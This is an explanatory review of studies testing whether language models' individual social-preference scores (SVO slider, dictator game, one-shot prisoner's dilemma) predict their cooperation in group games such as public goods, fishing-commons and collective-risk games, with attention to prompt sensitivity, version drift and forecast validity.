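# How well individual social-preference measures of language models predict their play in groups

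## The individual tests and the group games they are meant to forecast

Large language models are programs trained to predict and generate text. Companies and researchers increasingly run them as agents, whose output triggers actions such as buying something or running an analysis. Some of these agents work in groups that share a supply of resources. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) describes teams of models that analyse data and write scientific reports together on a limited budget of processor hours or paid credits. Someone choosing a model for such a team may have only modest evidence, such as the model having split a sum of money evenly with a stranger in a test it took alone. They want to know what many copies of that model, or a mixture of it and other models, will do with the shared budget.

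Solo tests are appealing because they require little computation. A questionnaire with six items takes six answers. A game with six players and ten rounds takes sixty, and the history each player must read grows every round. Realistic team tasks require even more. The economic games that Kumar and colleagues ran on 41 models were a median of 67 times faster than their scientific team tasks and used 38 times fewer tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure usage. But a solo test is useful here only if it predicts how models behave in groups. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) ask whether the preferences a model expresses in standard tests predict its behaviour in strategic settings, and note that earlier work has rarely checked.

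An individual measure is the score a model gets when tested alone. Group play is what a model does over several rounds with other players whose choices affect the result.

### Tests of one model alone

Allocation questionnaires ask the model to make a series of choices about how to divide money between itself and another party. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) presents one designed for people, which researchers have since adapted for models. Its score, social value orientation (SVO), is an angle that shows how much weight the chooser gives to the other party's payoff relative to its own.

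A one-shot game choice is a decision in a game that has stated payoffs and is played only once. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between itself and a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested language models on both games and on several repeated games.

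Stated intentions are a model's answers to direct questions about what it would do, what it values or which course of action is better. For instance, in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked models at several points in a game which of two strategies would earn more. They asked in separate calls and kept the answers out of the game.

Experimenters deliberately design these tests so that the model's choice has no consequences for it in a later round. The recipient in a dictator game can do nothing, so the size of the gift reflects the giver's concern for the recipient and whatever the wording of the prompt suggests, with little influence from strategy. This also makes the gift a doubtful guide to behavior in settings where strategy matters.

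### The rules of the group games

Most of the games are social dilemmas, situations in which each player gains by holding back but all lose if everyone does.

The public goods game is the standard case. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used with people, and that Bin Tareaf later used with models, four players each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds. Every player decides how many points to put into a common pool, and each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to all four players, whoever put it there. If *g* is a player's own contribution and *G* the total of all four, the player earns

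20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*

in that round. A contributed point therefore costs its giver 0.6 and brings the group 1.6. If all four players give everything, each ends the round with 32 points; if nobody gives, each keeps 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything earns 44, and the three givers earn 24 apiece. Giving nothing is the most profitable choice whatever the others do, even though the group earns most when everyone gives everything. Both experiments also include a variant in which players, having seen the contributions, can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

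Small changes to the game's numbers change a lot how much a player gains by keeping points. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) paired models for twenty rounds, gave each model 10 points per round, multiplied the pooled contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. A contributed point then returns 0.8 to the giver, who loses only 0.2. A model that gives generously under these terms might not do so in the four-player game, where the giver loses three times as much per point.

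The repeated prisoner's dilemma reduces the conflict to two players and two options. In each round, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. A player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 each, while two who defect throughout earn 10 each. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave this game to 25 models. The prompt includes the payoffs, the number of rounds and the record so far, and it uses neutral labels such as "Option J" in place of "cooperate" and "defect".

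In a common-pool resource game, players draw on a shared stock that shrinks or collapses if they take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of such games. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, the simulation carries them all out at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most twelve months.

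The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 per agent. Suppose each agent takes 12 instead. The first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons again, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake after a total catch of 160 tons. If each had taken 10 tons a month, they would have caught 600 over the year. An agent can overfish without being greedy if it fails to work out how its catch affects next month's stock.

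Kumar and colleagues use a version with no regrowth. Ten players may each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and the game triples whatever they leave and divides it equally among them. Each unit a player takes adds 1 to its earnings but reduces its share of the remainder by 0.3. Each player earns 10 if everyone takes the maximum and 30 if everyone takes nothing.

In the collective-risk game, six players try to avoid a shared loss. Each starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have not contributed. If it falls short, there is a probability *p* that they all lose what they have left. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment with people, who played for euros at loss risks of 90, 50 and 10 per cent. Their contributions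 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and is sure to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect (1 − *p*) × 40 units, where *p* is the risk of losing everything. The expected earnings are equal at *p* = ½. At a risk of 0.9, contributing nothing leaves each player with only 4 units on average, so the group does far better by meeting the target. At a risk of 0.1, the average is 36, and a group that cares only about average earnings should not try to meet the target. Contributing the fair share is therefore sensible at some risk levels and wasteful at others, so the game helps distinguish players who respond to the stakes from those who contribute their share out of habit.

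### Who fills the seats

The rules of a game do not specify who the other players are. In self-play, copies of one model fill every seat. GovSim uses self-play as standard. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents, each running its own instance of the same model. A mixed group contains different models, or combines a model with people or with scripted players, which follow a fixed rule written by the experimenter.

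Self-play is easy to set up, but its results are easy to misread. At a risk of 0.9, a model that weighs the risk and one that always pays an equal share will produce identical games if each plays only with its own copies. Huynh and colleagues give this as a reason to vary the other players as well as the stakes. They test six copies of a model together, then one model with five scripted partners, then groups of six that mix two models, with one to five copies of the first. Copies also make the same errors. If a model misjudges the sustainable catch by two tons, all five agents fishing the lake do so, whereas in a mixed group a more cautious model might make up the difference.

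Experimenters differ in how much they tell the model about its scripted partners. Abels and colleagues reduce the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games to two players and one to five rounds, and they state the partner's rule in the prompt. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, the models have to infer the rule from past moves. This second setup is closer to most real deployments and demands more of the model than an individual test does.

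Repeating a game with the same partners also differs from repeating it with changing partners. Fehr and Gächter kept some groups of four together for all ten rounds and reshuffled others every round from a pool of 24 people. Reshuffled players gain experience with the game but have almost no chance to build a relationship, so their play is close to a series of one-shot choices. Language-model studies mostly keep the group fixed.

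### What group play adds to a single choice

Even if an individual score accurately measures the weight a model gives to another party's payoff, a forecast of group play based on it can still fail, because actions in a game depend on more than preferences. Abels and colleagues point out that cooperation may come from concern for the partner, the hope of getting something in return or a mistaken expectation of what the partner will do, and that apparent selfishness may come from planning too few steps ahead.

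A player's choices in a group game also depend on what it expects the other players to do. Huynh and colleagues prove that the collective-risk game, at a risk of 0.9, has two kinds of stable outcome, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own total: either nobody contributes, or the pool reaches exactly 120. A player who expects 100 units from the other five does well to supply the missing 20. With the same concern for the others, but expecting nothing from them, it does well to keep everything, because its own 40 units cannot reach the target and would protect nobody. In GovSim, the talk between harvests can shift such expectations from one month to the next, and a questionnaire has no equivalent.

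Players also react to what has already happened. Conditional cooperation means contributing more when others contribute more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, measured it in people by asking how much each would give for different levels of giving by the others. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the method in the four-player game with 20 tokens. Participants filled in a table with 21 entries, one for each average contribution from 0 to 20, and a random draw made one group member's table count for real money. On average their answers followed the line

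own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution

This line is enough to make cooperation decay. If four players all follow it, expect the others to repeat their last contribution, and contribute 8 points each in the first round, they each give about 4.4 in the second round, 2.8 in the third, 2.1 in the fourth and 1.9 in the fifth, and contributions settle near 1.7. Four players who also start at 8 but match the others exactly stay at 8. A test that recorded only the opening contribution would give both groups the same score. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that contributions in groups of people typically start fairly high and decline, and as in the first group, this can happen even when no player sets out to give nothing. The full table is a much better individual measure for this purpose than one number, but Fischbacher and Gächter found that people's beliefs helped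 explain their contributions beyond what the tables predicted.

A known last round can make selfish players look cooperative. In the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish a defection, so a player who cares only about its own points defects. If both players foresee this, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts no cooperation at all, but it depends on each player expecting the other to reason in the same way. Against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, while defecting throughout earns 14. An evaluator who had correctly measured the player as selfish, and so forecast defection, would be wrong in nine rounds out of ten. Affonso observed a similar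 pattern in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose cooperation stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten. A one-shot choice has no later rounds to consider, so it resembles the last round of a repeated game more than the first.

Thresholds magnify small errors in individual forecasts. In the public goods game, each point contributed pays out 1.6, so a forecast that is off by one point misjudges the group's total earnings by 0.6, and one that is off by two points misjudges them by 1.2. In the collective-risk game, a small error can change the whole outcome. If five players give 20 units each and the sixth gives 18 because it skipped its payment in the last round, the pool reaches 118, two units short of the target, and all six risk losing their savings. At a risk of 0.9, the expected payoff of each of the five falls from 20 units to 2. A forecast that all six would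 give 20 is off by a tenth for one player, but it wrongly predicts that the group will reach the target. Overpayment makes the outcome less sensitive to such errors, because a group that tends to give 22 each can absorb a shortfall that would make a group giving exactly 20 each miss the target.

Finally, a model's partners change what it does. If the other five players are scripted to always give 4, the pool reaches 200 without the sixth player, whose contributions are wasted. Those contributions are also wasted if the five always give 0, but they decide the outcome if the five give their fair share. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models that cooperated fully with copies of themselves fell into mutual defection when paired with a small model that defected.

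Even the description of a partner can change how much a model contributes. Long and Teplica told models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves, with the same payoffs. Contributions rose or fell between the two conditions, depending on the instructions the models had received. In the two-player studies, the models were always playing a different model, even when told they were playing themselves, so the difference came from the description.

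## Measuring one model's social preferences and checking that the score is stable

A model's individual score can support a forecast only if measuring the model again with slightly different wording gives about the same score. Psychologists have a questionnaire that gives stable scores for people. Language models' scores are often unstable, and several audits from 2025 and 2026 measured how much they vary.

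### Scoring the slider questionnaire

The social value orientation test of Murphy and colleagues has six main items. In each one, the chooser picks a division of points between itself and an anonymous person, from a range that runs in a straight line between two endpoints. The table gives the endpoints, the choices that maximize the chooser's own points, and the choices that maximize the pair's total. The chooser's points come first.

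| Item | One end | Other end | Highest own payoff | Highest joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | any (own payoff is always 85) | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | any (total is always 150) |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |

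To score the answers, the evaluator averages the six payoffs the chooser took and the six it gave, subtracts 50 from each average, and converts the ratio into an angle:

angle = arctan((mean other − 50) / (mean self − 50))

The endpoints lie roughly on a circle around the point (50, 50), so the angle shows which way the chooser leans from that centre. An angle near zero means the chooser gives almost no weight to the other person's payoff, and 45 degrees means the chooser weighs both payoffs equally.

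The selfish chooser takes 92.5 points on average. The other person's average depends on item 1, where the chooser receives 85 points whatever it picks. If it gives the other person 85, their average is 55.8 points and the angle is arctan(5.8/42.5), or 7.8 degrees. If it gives them 15, the angle is −7.8 degrees. A chooser who maximises the joint total faces a similar tie in item 5. If it picks 75 points each, both averages are 80 and the angle is arctan(30/30), or 45 degrees. Keeping 100 points in that item lowers the angle to 37.1 degrees, and giving 100 to the other person raises it to 52.9.

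Murphy and colleagues also scored a perfect altruist, who always gives the other person the most (61.4 degrees), and a perfect competitor, who always maximises its lead over the other person (−16.3 degrees). They placed the category boundaries halfway between neighbouring types. A score below −12.04 degrees counts as competitive, one between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualistic, one between 22.45 and 57.15 as prosocial, and one above 57.15 as altruistic. They recommend using the angle rather than the category where possible. The categories separate models that score 22 and 23 degrees but group together models that score 23 and 57.

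The angle does not reliably separate a preference for equality from a preference for the largest joint gain, though the two lead to different play in groups. A chooser who always picks the most equal division scores 37.5 degrees, which is inside the range for a joint maximiser. In a public goods game, the pool pays everyone equally, so players earn the same only if they contribute the same. A player who cares about equality therefore matches the others, even when they give nothing, while a joint maximiser gives everything regardless. Murphy and colleagues provide nine optional items that separate these motives. Of 79 people who answered prosocially throughout, 54 per cent were closer to equality and 45 per cent closer to joint gain. An evaluator who wants to forecast group play should probably include the extra items.

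The score is stable in people. Murphy and colleagues gave the slider to 46 people twice, a week apart. The two sets of angles correlated at 0.915, and 41 of the 46 people stayed in the same category. The same researchers also gave an older questionnaire to 44 people twice, and the correlation was only 0.599. For *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) measured 495 people every month for six months.

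A language model can easily pass a test that repeats the same question, because it gives much the same answer to identical text when the evaluator allows little randomness in the reply. A better test changes how the choice is presented without changing the choice itself.

### What the slider shows in language models

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the six items, each with nine numbered options, to eight models, four of them from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option number at the start of its reply, instead of sampling answers. Multiplying these probabilities across the items gives a probability for each of the 531,441 possible answer sheets, and so a full distribution of angles. This treats the six answers as independent. The method works only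 with models that expose their probabilities and can answer without reasoning first.

The researchers varied the prompt and the order of the options. One prompt asked the model to choose what it preferred as a participant, and the other asked it to predict, as an expert, what a participant would choose. On average, the prediction prompt raised the score and reversing the options lowered it. Most models' scores changed little between the prompts, but GPT-5.4's went from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in their standard order. Reversing the options lowered the scores of Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano but raised that of GPT-5.4.

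The endpoints in the table show how much a habit of picking early options could distort the result. A model that always picked the first option would score 30.5 degrees and count as prosocial. With the list reversed, it would score 14.7 degrees and count as individualistic. A model that chose at random would average about 22.6 degrees, almost exactly on the boundary between the two categories. All the average scores that Saponara and colleagues plot lie between 8 and 37 degrees, the range of the most common human scores. But choosing at random or always picking the same position also gives scores in that range, so a score there is weak evidence that a model has human-like preferences.

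The slider has a built-in check that can detect such habits. Its six items cover every pair of four ideal choices: altruistic (50, 100), prosocial (85, 85), individualistic (100, 50) and competitive (85, 15). Each answer ranks one member of a pair above the other, and the six rankings should combine into one consistent order. A model that always picks the first option ranks the choices in a circle, with (85, 85) above (85, 15), (85, 15) above (100, 50), and (100, 50) above (85, 85). Always picking the last option produces the same circle in reverse. A model that picks endpoints at random has a 24 in 64 chance of a consistent order. Murphy and colleagues found fully consistent rankings in 98 per cent of people. If a model's rankings are circular, its angle probably does not measure a preference.

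### Dictator games

Item 5 of the slider is already a small dictator game, in which the chooser divides 150 points but must keep at least 50. In the full dictator game, the chooser can keep everything. Because the total is fixed, the amount given measures only how the chooser weighs its own payoff against the recipient's, or against an equal split. It doesn't measure whether the chooser would give up some of its own payoff to increase the total, as contributors to a public good do.

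People give away about 28 per cent on average, according to the meta-analysis that Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) use as a benchmark in *Benevolent Dictators?*. Most of the eight models they tested, including DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini, typically gave half. When models didn't split evenly, they usually gave more than half; Qwen 2.5 7B was the main exception. Bin Tareaf likewise found that none of twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave an amount within five percentage points of the human average.

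For some models, an apparently strong preference for an even split depends on the role the prompt assigns. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models with different pot sizes, with and without asking for reasons. The prompt made the model either Player A, who divides the pot, or an adviser to Player A. The table shows the offers implied by their regression estimates when the prompt does not ask for reasons. It omits pot size, which made no meaningful difference.

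| Model | Offer when advising (%) | Offer when playing, third-person description (%) | Offer when playing, first-person description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
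| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |

OLMo 2 offers about half in every role, and Gemma 3 never offers anything. Llama 4 Scout recommends giving almost nothing but gives nearly half when it plays, so an evaluator who tried only one of these prompts would call it either selfish or fair, depending on the prompt. Even changing the description from third person to first person cuts Mistral Small 3.1's offer from 44 per cent to 16 per cent.

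Cook and colleagues also fitted a standard model of inequality aversion to the offers. If *p* is the share the divider gives away, the value of an offer is

(1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

where α measures the dislike of keeping more than half and β the dislike of ending up with less than half. As long as the gift is below half, giving another hundredth of the pot costs the divider one hundredth and saves it 2α hundredths of discomfort. The divider therefore does best to share equally if α is above 0.5 and to keep everything if α is below 0.5. The human estimate that Cook and colleagues cite corresponds to an α of about 0.42. For eight of the nine models they could fit, α lies between about 1.5 and 3.7. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17. (Gemma 3's offers never varied, which made the estimation impossible.)

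The offers hardly change with the size of the pot, so Cook and colleagues regard these preferences as consistent. But a single α cannot describe a model that gives nothing in one role and half in another. Their further tests are also evidence against consistency, because describing the decision as a currency exchange, which hides the social setting, moved models towards keeping more.

The reasons the models gave raise a different doubt, because they suggest that some models confuse this game with the better-known ultimatum game. In this game, the divider keeps the whole pot if the recipient rejects the offer, whereas in the ultimatum game a rejection leaves the divider with nothing. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 per cent by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3 defended an offer near zero with "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both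 arguments fit only the ultimatum game. An offer made to avoid rejection is strategic, so it is weak evidence of concern for the recipient. However, stated reasons may not reflect how a model arrived at its offer.

Cook and colleagues checked that the models could handle this kind of problem by adding a game in which the recipient chooses which of the two shares to take. An equal split is both the fair and the selfish choice in this game, and offers from all eight models tested clustered near half. Gemma 3 was one of them, so an inability to divide a pot evenly does not explain its zero offers in the dictator game.

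### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma brings in what the player expects of its partner. Suppose a player values each of its partner's points at *w* of its own points, and thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *q*. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating costs the player 2 points if the partner cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 if it defects (0 instead of 1), or 1 + *q* on average. It gives the partner 3 or 4 extra points, or 4 − *q* on average. The player should cooperate when

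*w* > (1 + *q*) / (4 − *q*)

This threshold is 0.25 for a player that is sure the partner will defect and 0.67 for one that is sure the partner will cooperate. A player with a *w* of 0.5 would therefore cooperate with a partner it distrusts and defect against one it trusts. A player that likes to return favours would do the opposite. An evaluator cannot tell these players apart from one answer, and learns more by asking twice, once saying that the partner has cooperated and once that it has defected.

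In experiments, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in the one-shot game, according to the meta-analysis that Affonso cites. The large recent comparisons of language models mostly use repeated games, so their main cooperation rates combine a model's first choice with its reactions to its partner.

### How far presentation moves the score

Bin Tareaf ran the most systematic test of how presentation affects play. Two copies of each model played the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs under a standard prompt and 10 under each variation. This is technically group play, with only two players, but solo tests rely on the same kind of prompt and have the same weaknesses.

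Alibaba's Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds under the standard prompt. When Bin Tareaf changed only the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, cooperation dropped by 58 percentage points. The same swap lowered cooperation by 40 points in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-8B, cooperated in every round of all 30 standard runs, but adding an instruction to reason step by step before answering lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Identical results across runs can look reliable even when a small change to the prompt would reverse them, because repeating a prompt measures only the randomness in the model's replies.

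Bin Tareaf separated changes of content from changes of presentation in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and a game about agreeing on names. Content changes included a selfish or generous persona, a moral description of the actions, a shorter memory, a larger group and the step-by-step instruction. They shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presentation changes, such as reordering the actions, putting the persona in a table or telling the history as a story, shifted it significantly in 8 of 71.

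A selfish persona should change a model's behaviour, so many of the 56 shifts are not faults. The 8 shifts after format changes are more concerning, because the game itself had not changed. The rate of 8 in 71 is low and suggests that most format changes don't affect most models, but it may be an underestimate. With only ten runs per variation and a strict correction for multiple tests, the audit would have missed many moderate shifts. Neither count includes dictator giving, because the one-shot games had too few runs for significance tests.

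Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found larger effects from format alone. They told models to be strategic and maximise their payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and wrote this persona as prose, a bullet list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bullet list than with the prose. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2, so a stability check on DeepSeek's model alone would have missed the problem.

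Changing the format of a persona can switch a model's behavior almost completely. Against a scripted partner that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with its persona in a table than with its persona in prose. Defecting against this partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the model must have cooperated in practically every round with the prose persona and defected in practically every round with the table.

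Ye and colleagues also found that moral language in the instructions raised cooperation, while changing the format of the game history mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore test different personas and game descriptions before testing different history formats.

The system prompt, the standing instruction that a company places before every conversation, can also change how much a model gives. Einwiller and colleagues ran their dictator game with eight system prompts. Short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant." made little difference to most models. Longer ones, taken from published copies of the prompts behind the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots, made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini. Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin".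 Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 almost always stayed close to an even split.

Reasoning does not always have the effect it had on Qwen3-8B. Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without their built-in reasoning modes. Average cooperation changed from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent in Claude and from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent in Gemini. These averages cover many games and opponents, so larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Still, the small changes are a reason to measure the effect for each model rather than assume it is large.

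### Drift between versions

Even a carefully measured score can go out of date when the developer releases a new version of the model. Affonso compared generations of models on ten cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other dilemmas. The paper's opening figure labels the results as prisoner's dilemma cooperation, but its supplementary table shows they are averages over all ten games.

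Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini, 15.1 in GPT-4.1 Nano, 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 in GPT-5 Nano. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 in Gemini 3.

The OpenAI series begins with a Mini and ends with a Nano, a smaller class of model, so part of the fall in cooperation may reflect size. Cooperation still drops steeply within each class, from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent for the Minis and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent for the Nanos. Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would face 33 times more defection, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Moving to GPT-5 Mini would still raise defection sharply, from about 50 to 94 per cent.

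Larger and later models do not continue either trend. Affonso ran nine of them, once per pairing, against scripted players only. The small models also played one another, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. Among the nine, GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 and GPT-5.4 48.4. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7. Each rate comes from 56 to 90 games and has a margin of error between 6 and 10 points. The dip at GPT-5.3 is far too large to be noise, and the drop between the two Gemini versions is probably too large as well. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, so rates often change between models from the same developer, but not always.

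Saponara and colleagues found a similar change between model versions in a different game. Two players take turns with a growing pot, and on each turn a player either passes or takes three quarters of the pot, which ends the game. In a version that ends with an equal split if both players keep passing, GPT-5.1 always passed. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, almost always took the three-quarter share from the third turn on. Bin Tareaf found a change toward cooperation between two Alibaba models of the same size. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all of them.

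A score therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Researchers can't safely guess the next version's score from its developer or from the direction of past changes.

### A procedure for scoring a model

The following steps guard against the failures above.

1. Record the exact model version, the date, the randomness setting and whether reasoning is on. Use the system prompt and persona that the model will have in deployment, in the same format. A score under "You are a helpful assistant." may not carry over to an agent with three pages of instructions.

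2. Write about ten wordings of the task by hand, all with the same content. Einwiller and colleagues did this for the dictator game and asked each version ten times, for up to 100 answers per condition. For a dictator game, include both first-person and third-person descriptions.

3. Show the options in both orders equally often, and record which position the model picked. Shuffling alone hides the problem. A model that always picks the first action will appear to cooperate half the time, and on the slider it will average about 22.6 degrees, the same as a model that picks at random.

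4. Check that the model understands the task. Ask what each player would earn in a few cases, and whether the other player can refuse. On a comprehension test for the game with the growing pot, three of the eight models that Saponara and colleagues used had an overall success rate below 23 per cent. On the slider, check the six rankings for circles.

5. Keep refusals and unreadable answers in the record. Einwiller and colleagues dropped them, which could bias a score if a model refuses some kinds of request more than others.

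6. Calculate the margin of error from the differences between wordings. Suppose a model always cooperates under five wordings and always defects under the other five. Treating its 100 answers as independent gives 50 per cent cooperation with a margin of about 10 points. Treating the ten wordings as the sample gives a margin of about 31 points, which is a more honest account of what an eleventh wording might produce.

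7. Decide in advance how large a shift would count as a failure, and report the highest and lowest wording along with the average. Ye and colleagues provide a form for this, on which researchers state the claim and the planned variations before they report what moved. Repeat the test whenever the version or the system prompt changes.

A battery of several instruments, such as the fifteen that Abels and colleagues use, also reduces the dependence on any one task.

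These checks offset some of the savings from testing a model alone instead of in a group. Six slider items in ten wordings, two orders and ten repetitions require 1,200 answers, the same number as twenty runs of a ten-round game with six players. The solo prompts are shorter, however, because they include no game history. If a model exposes its option probabilities, the evaluator can also skip the repetitions and needs only 120 answers.

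## Deciding what counts as a good forecast

Once a model's score holds steady across wordings, an evaluator can ask how well the score forecasts the model's play in groups. Predictive validity is the strength of the link between a score and a separate, later behaviour. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, behaviour rises with the score in a perfectly straight line, and at 0 there is no linear trend. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation in behaviour that the score accounts for, so a score with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent.

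A correlation alone does not settle whether a test is useful, because people need forecasts for different decisions.

### Ranking models and predicting amounts

A rank forecast predicts which models will cooperate more than others, and a level forecast predicts how much each will cooperate. Suppose a test predicts that four models will contribute 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent of their points, and they actually contribute 65, 75, 85 and 95 per cent. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 35 percentage points too low.

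A company choosing between two models mainly needs a forecast that ranks them correctly, but to decide whether either is safe to deploy, it needs one that accurately predicts each model's level of cooperation. In GovSim's fishing scenario, a model whose copies each catch 11 tons a month ranks ahead of one whose copies each catch 12, but both run out of fish, the first in the fourth month and the second in the third.

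In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) reproduced the ranking of four human groups but matched their rates of behaviour less accurately. Their nine-round game is set in a settlement on Mars, where five players divide their time between maintaining shared infrastructure and gathering resources to score points. Players can also use "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the infrastructure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash played every role under four prompts, each describing a cultural outlook that an earlier study had measured in human players. The four prompts produced the same order of dirty-card use as the four human groups. Two of the rates were close to the human ones, but the other two were 4 and 7 per cent, compared with 8 and 11.5 per cent in people. With only four groups, a random ordering would match the human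 order one time in 24.

In the growing-pot game, Saponara and colleagues found a wider gap between getting the direction right and getting the amount right. They told models to act on the SVO scores of people who had played the game. Higher scores generally made the models less likely to take the larger share, as expected. But in the version where both players get nothing if they keep passing, flipping a coin at every turn came closer to the human rates than six of the eight models did.

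### Comparing models and comparing prompts

Both of these experiments compare prompts given to the same model, which is a different test from comparing models under the same prompt. In Slumbers and colleagues' experiment, Gemini players told to be selfish spent about a fifth as much time on the infrastructure as those told to be cooperative. This shows that Gemini can turn a description of a character into suitable moves, but it gives no reason to think that a questionnaire could distinguish Gemini from another model. Saponara and colleagues make the similar point that an SVO prompt can be useful for simulating people even if the model has no stable preferences of its own.

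Mixing comparisons between models with comparisons between personas can produce a high but misleading correlation. Suppose an evaluator gives ten models a selfish, a neutral and a generous persona, and plots all 30 questionnaire scores against contributions. If the persona accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in both, in the same direction, and the rest is unrelated, the overall correlation is 0.8, but the correlation among models with the same persona is zero. An evaluator who wants to choose between models should therefore calculate the correlation separately for each persona.

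### Average cooperation and group success

A forecast can get a group's average behaviour right and its result wrong. In the collective-risk game, six copies of one model might contribute exactly 120 units in total in every run, while six copies of another contribute 130 in half the runs and 110 in the other half. Both models average 20 units per player, but the first group always reaches the target and the second reaches it only half the time. To forecast success, an evaluator also needs to know how much a model's play varies from run to run.

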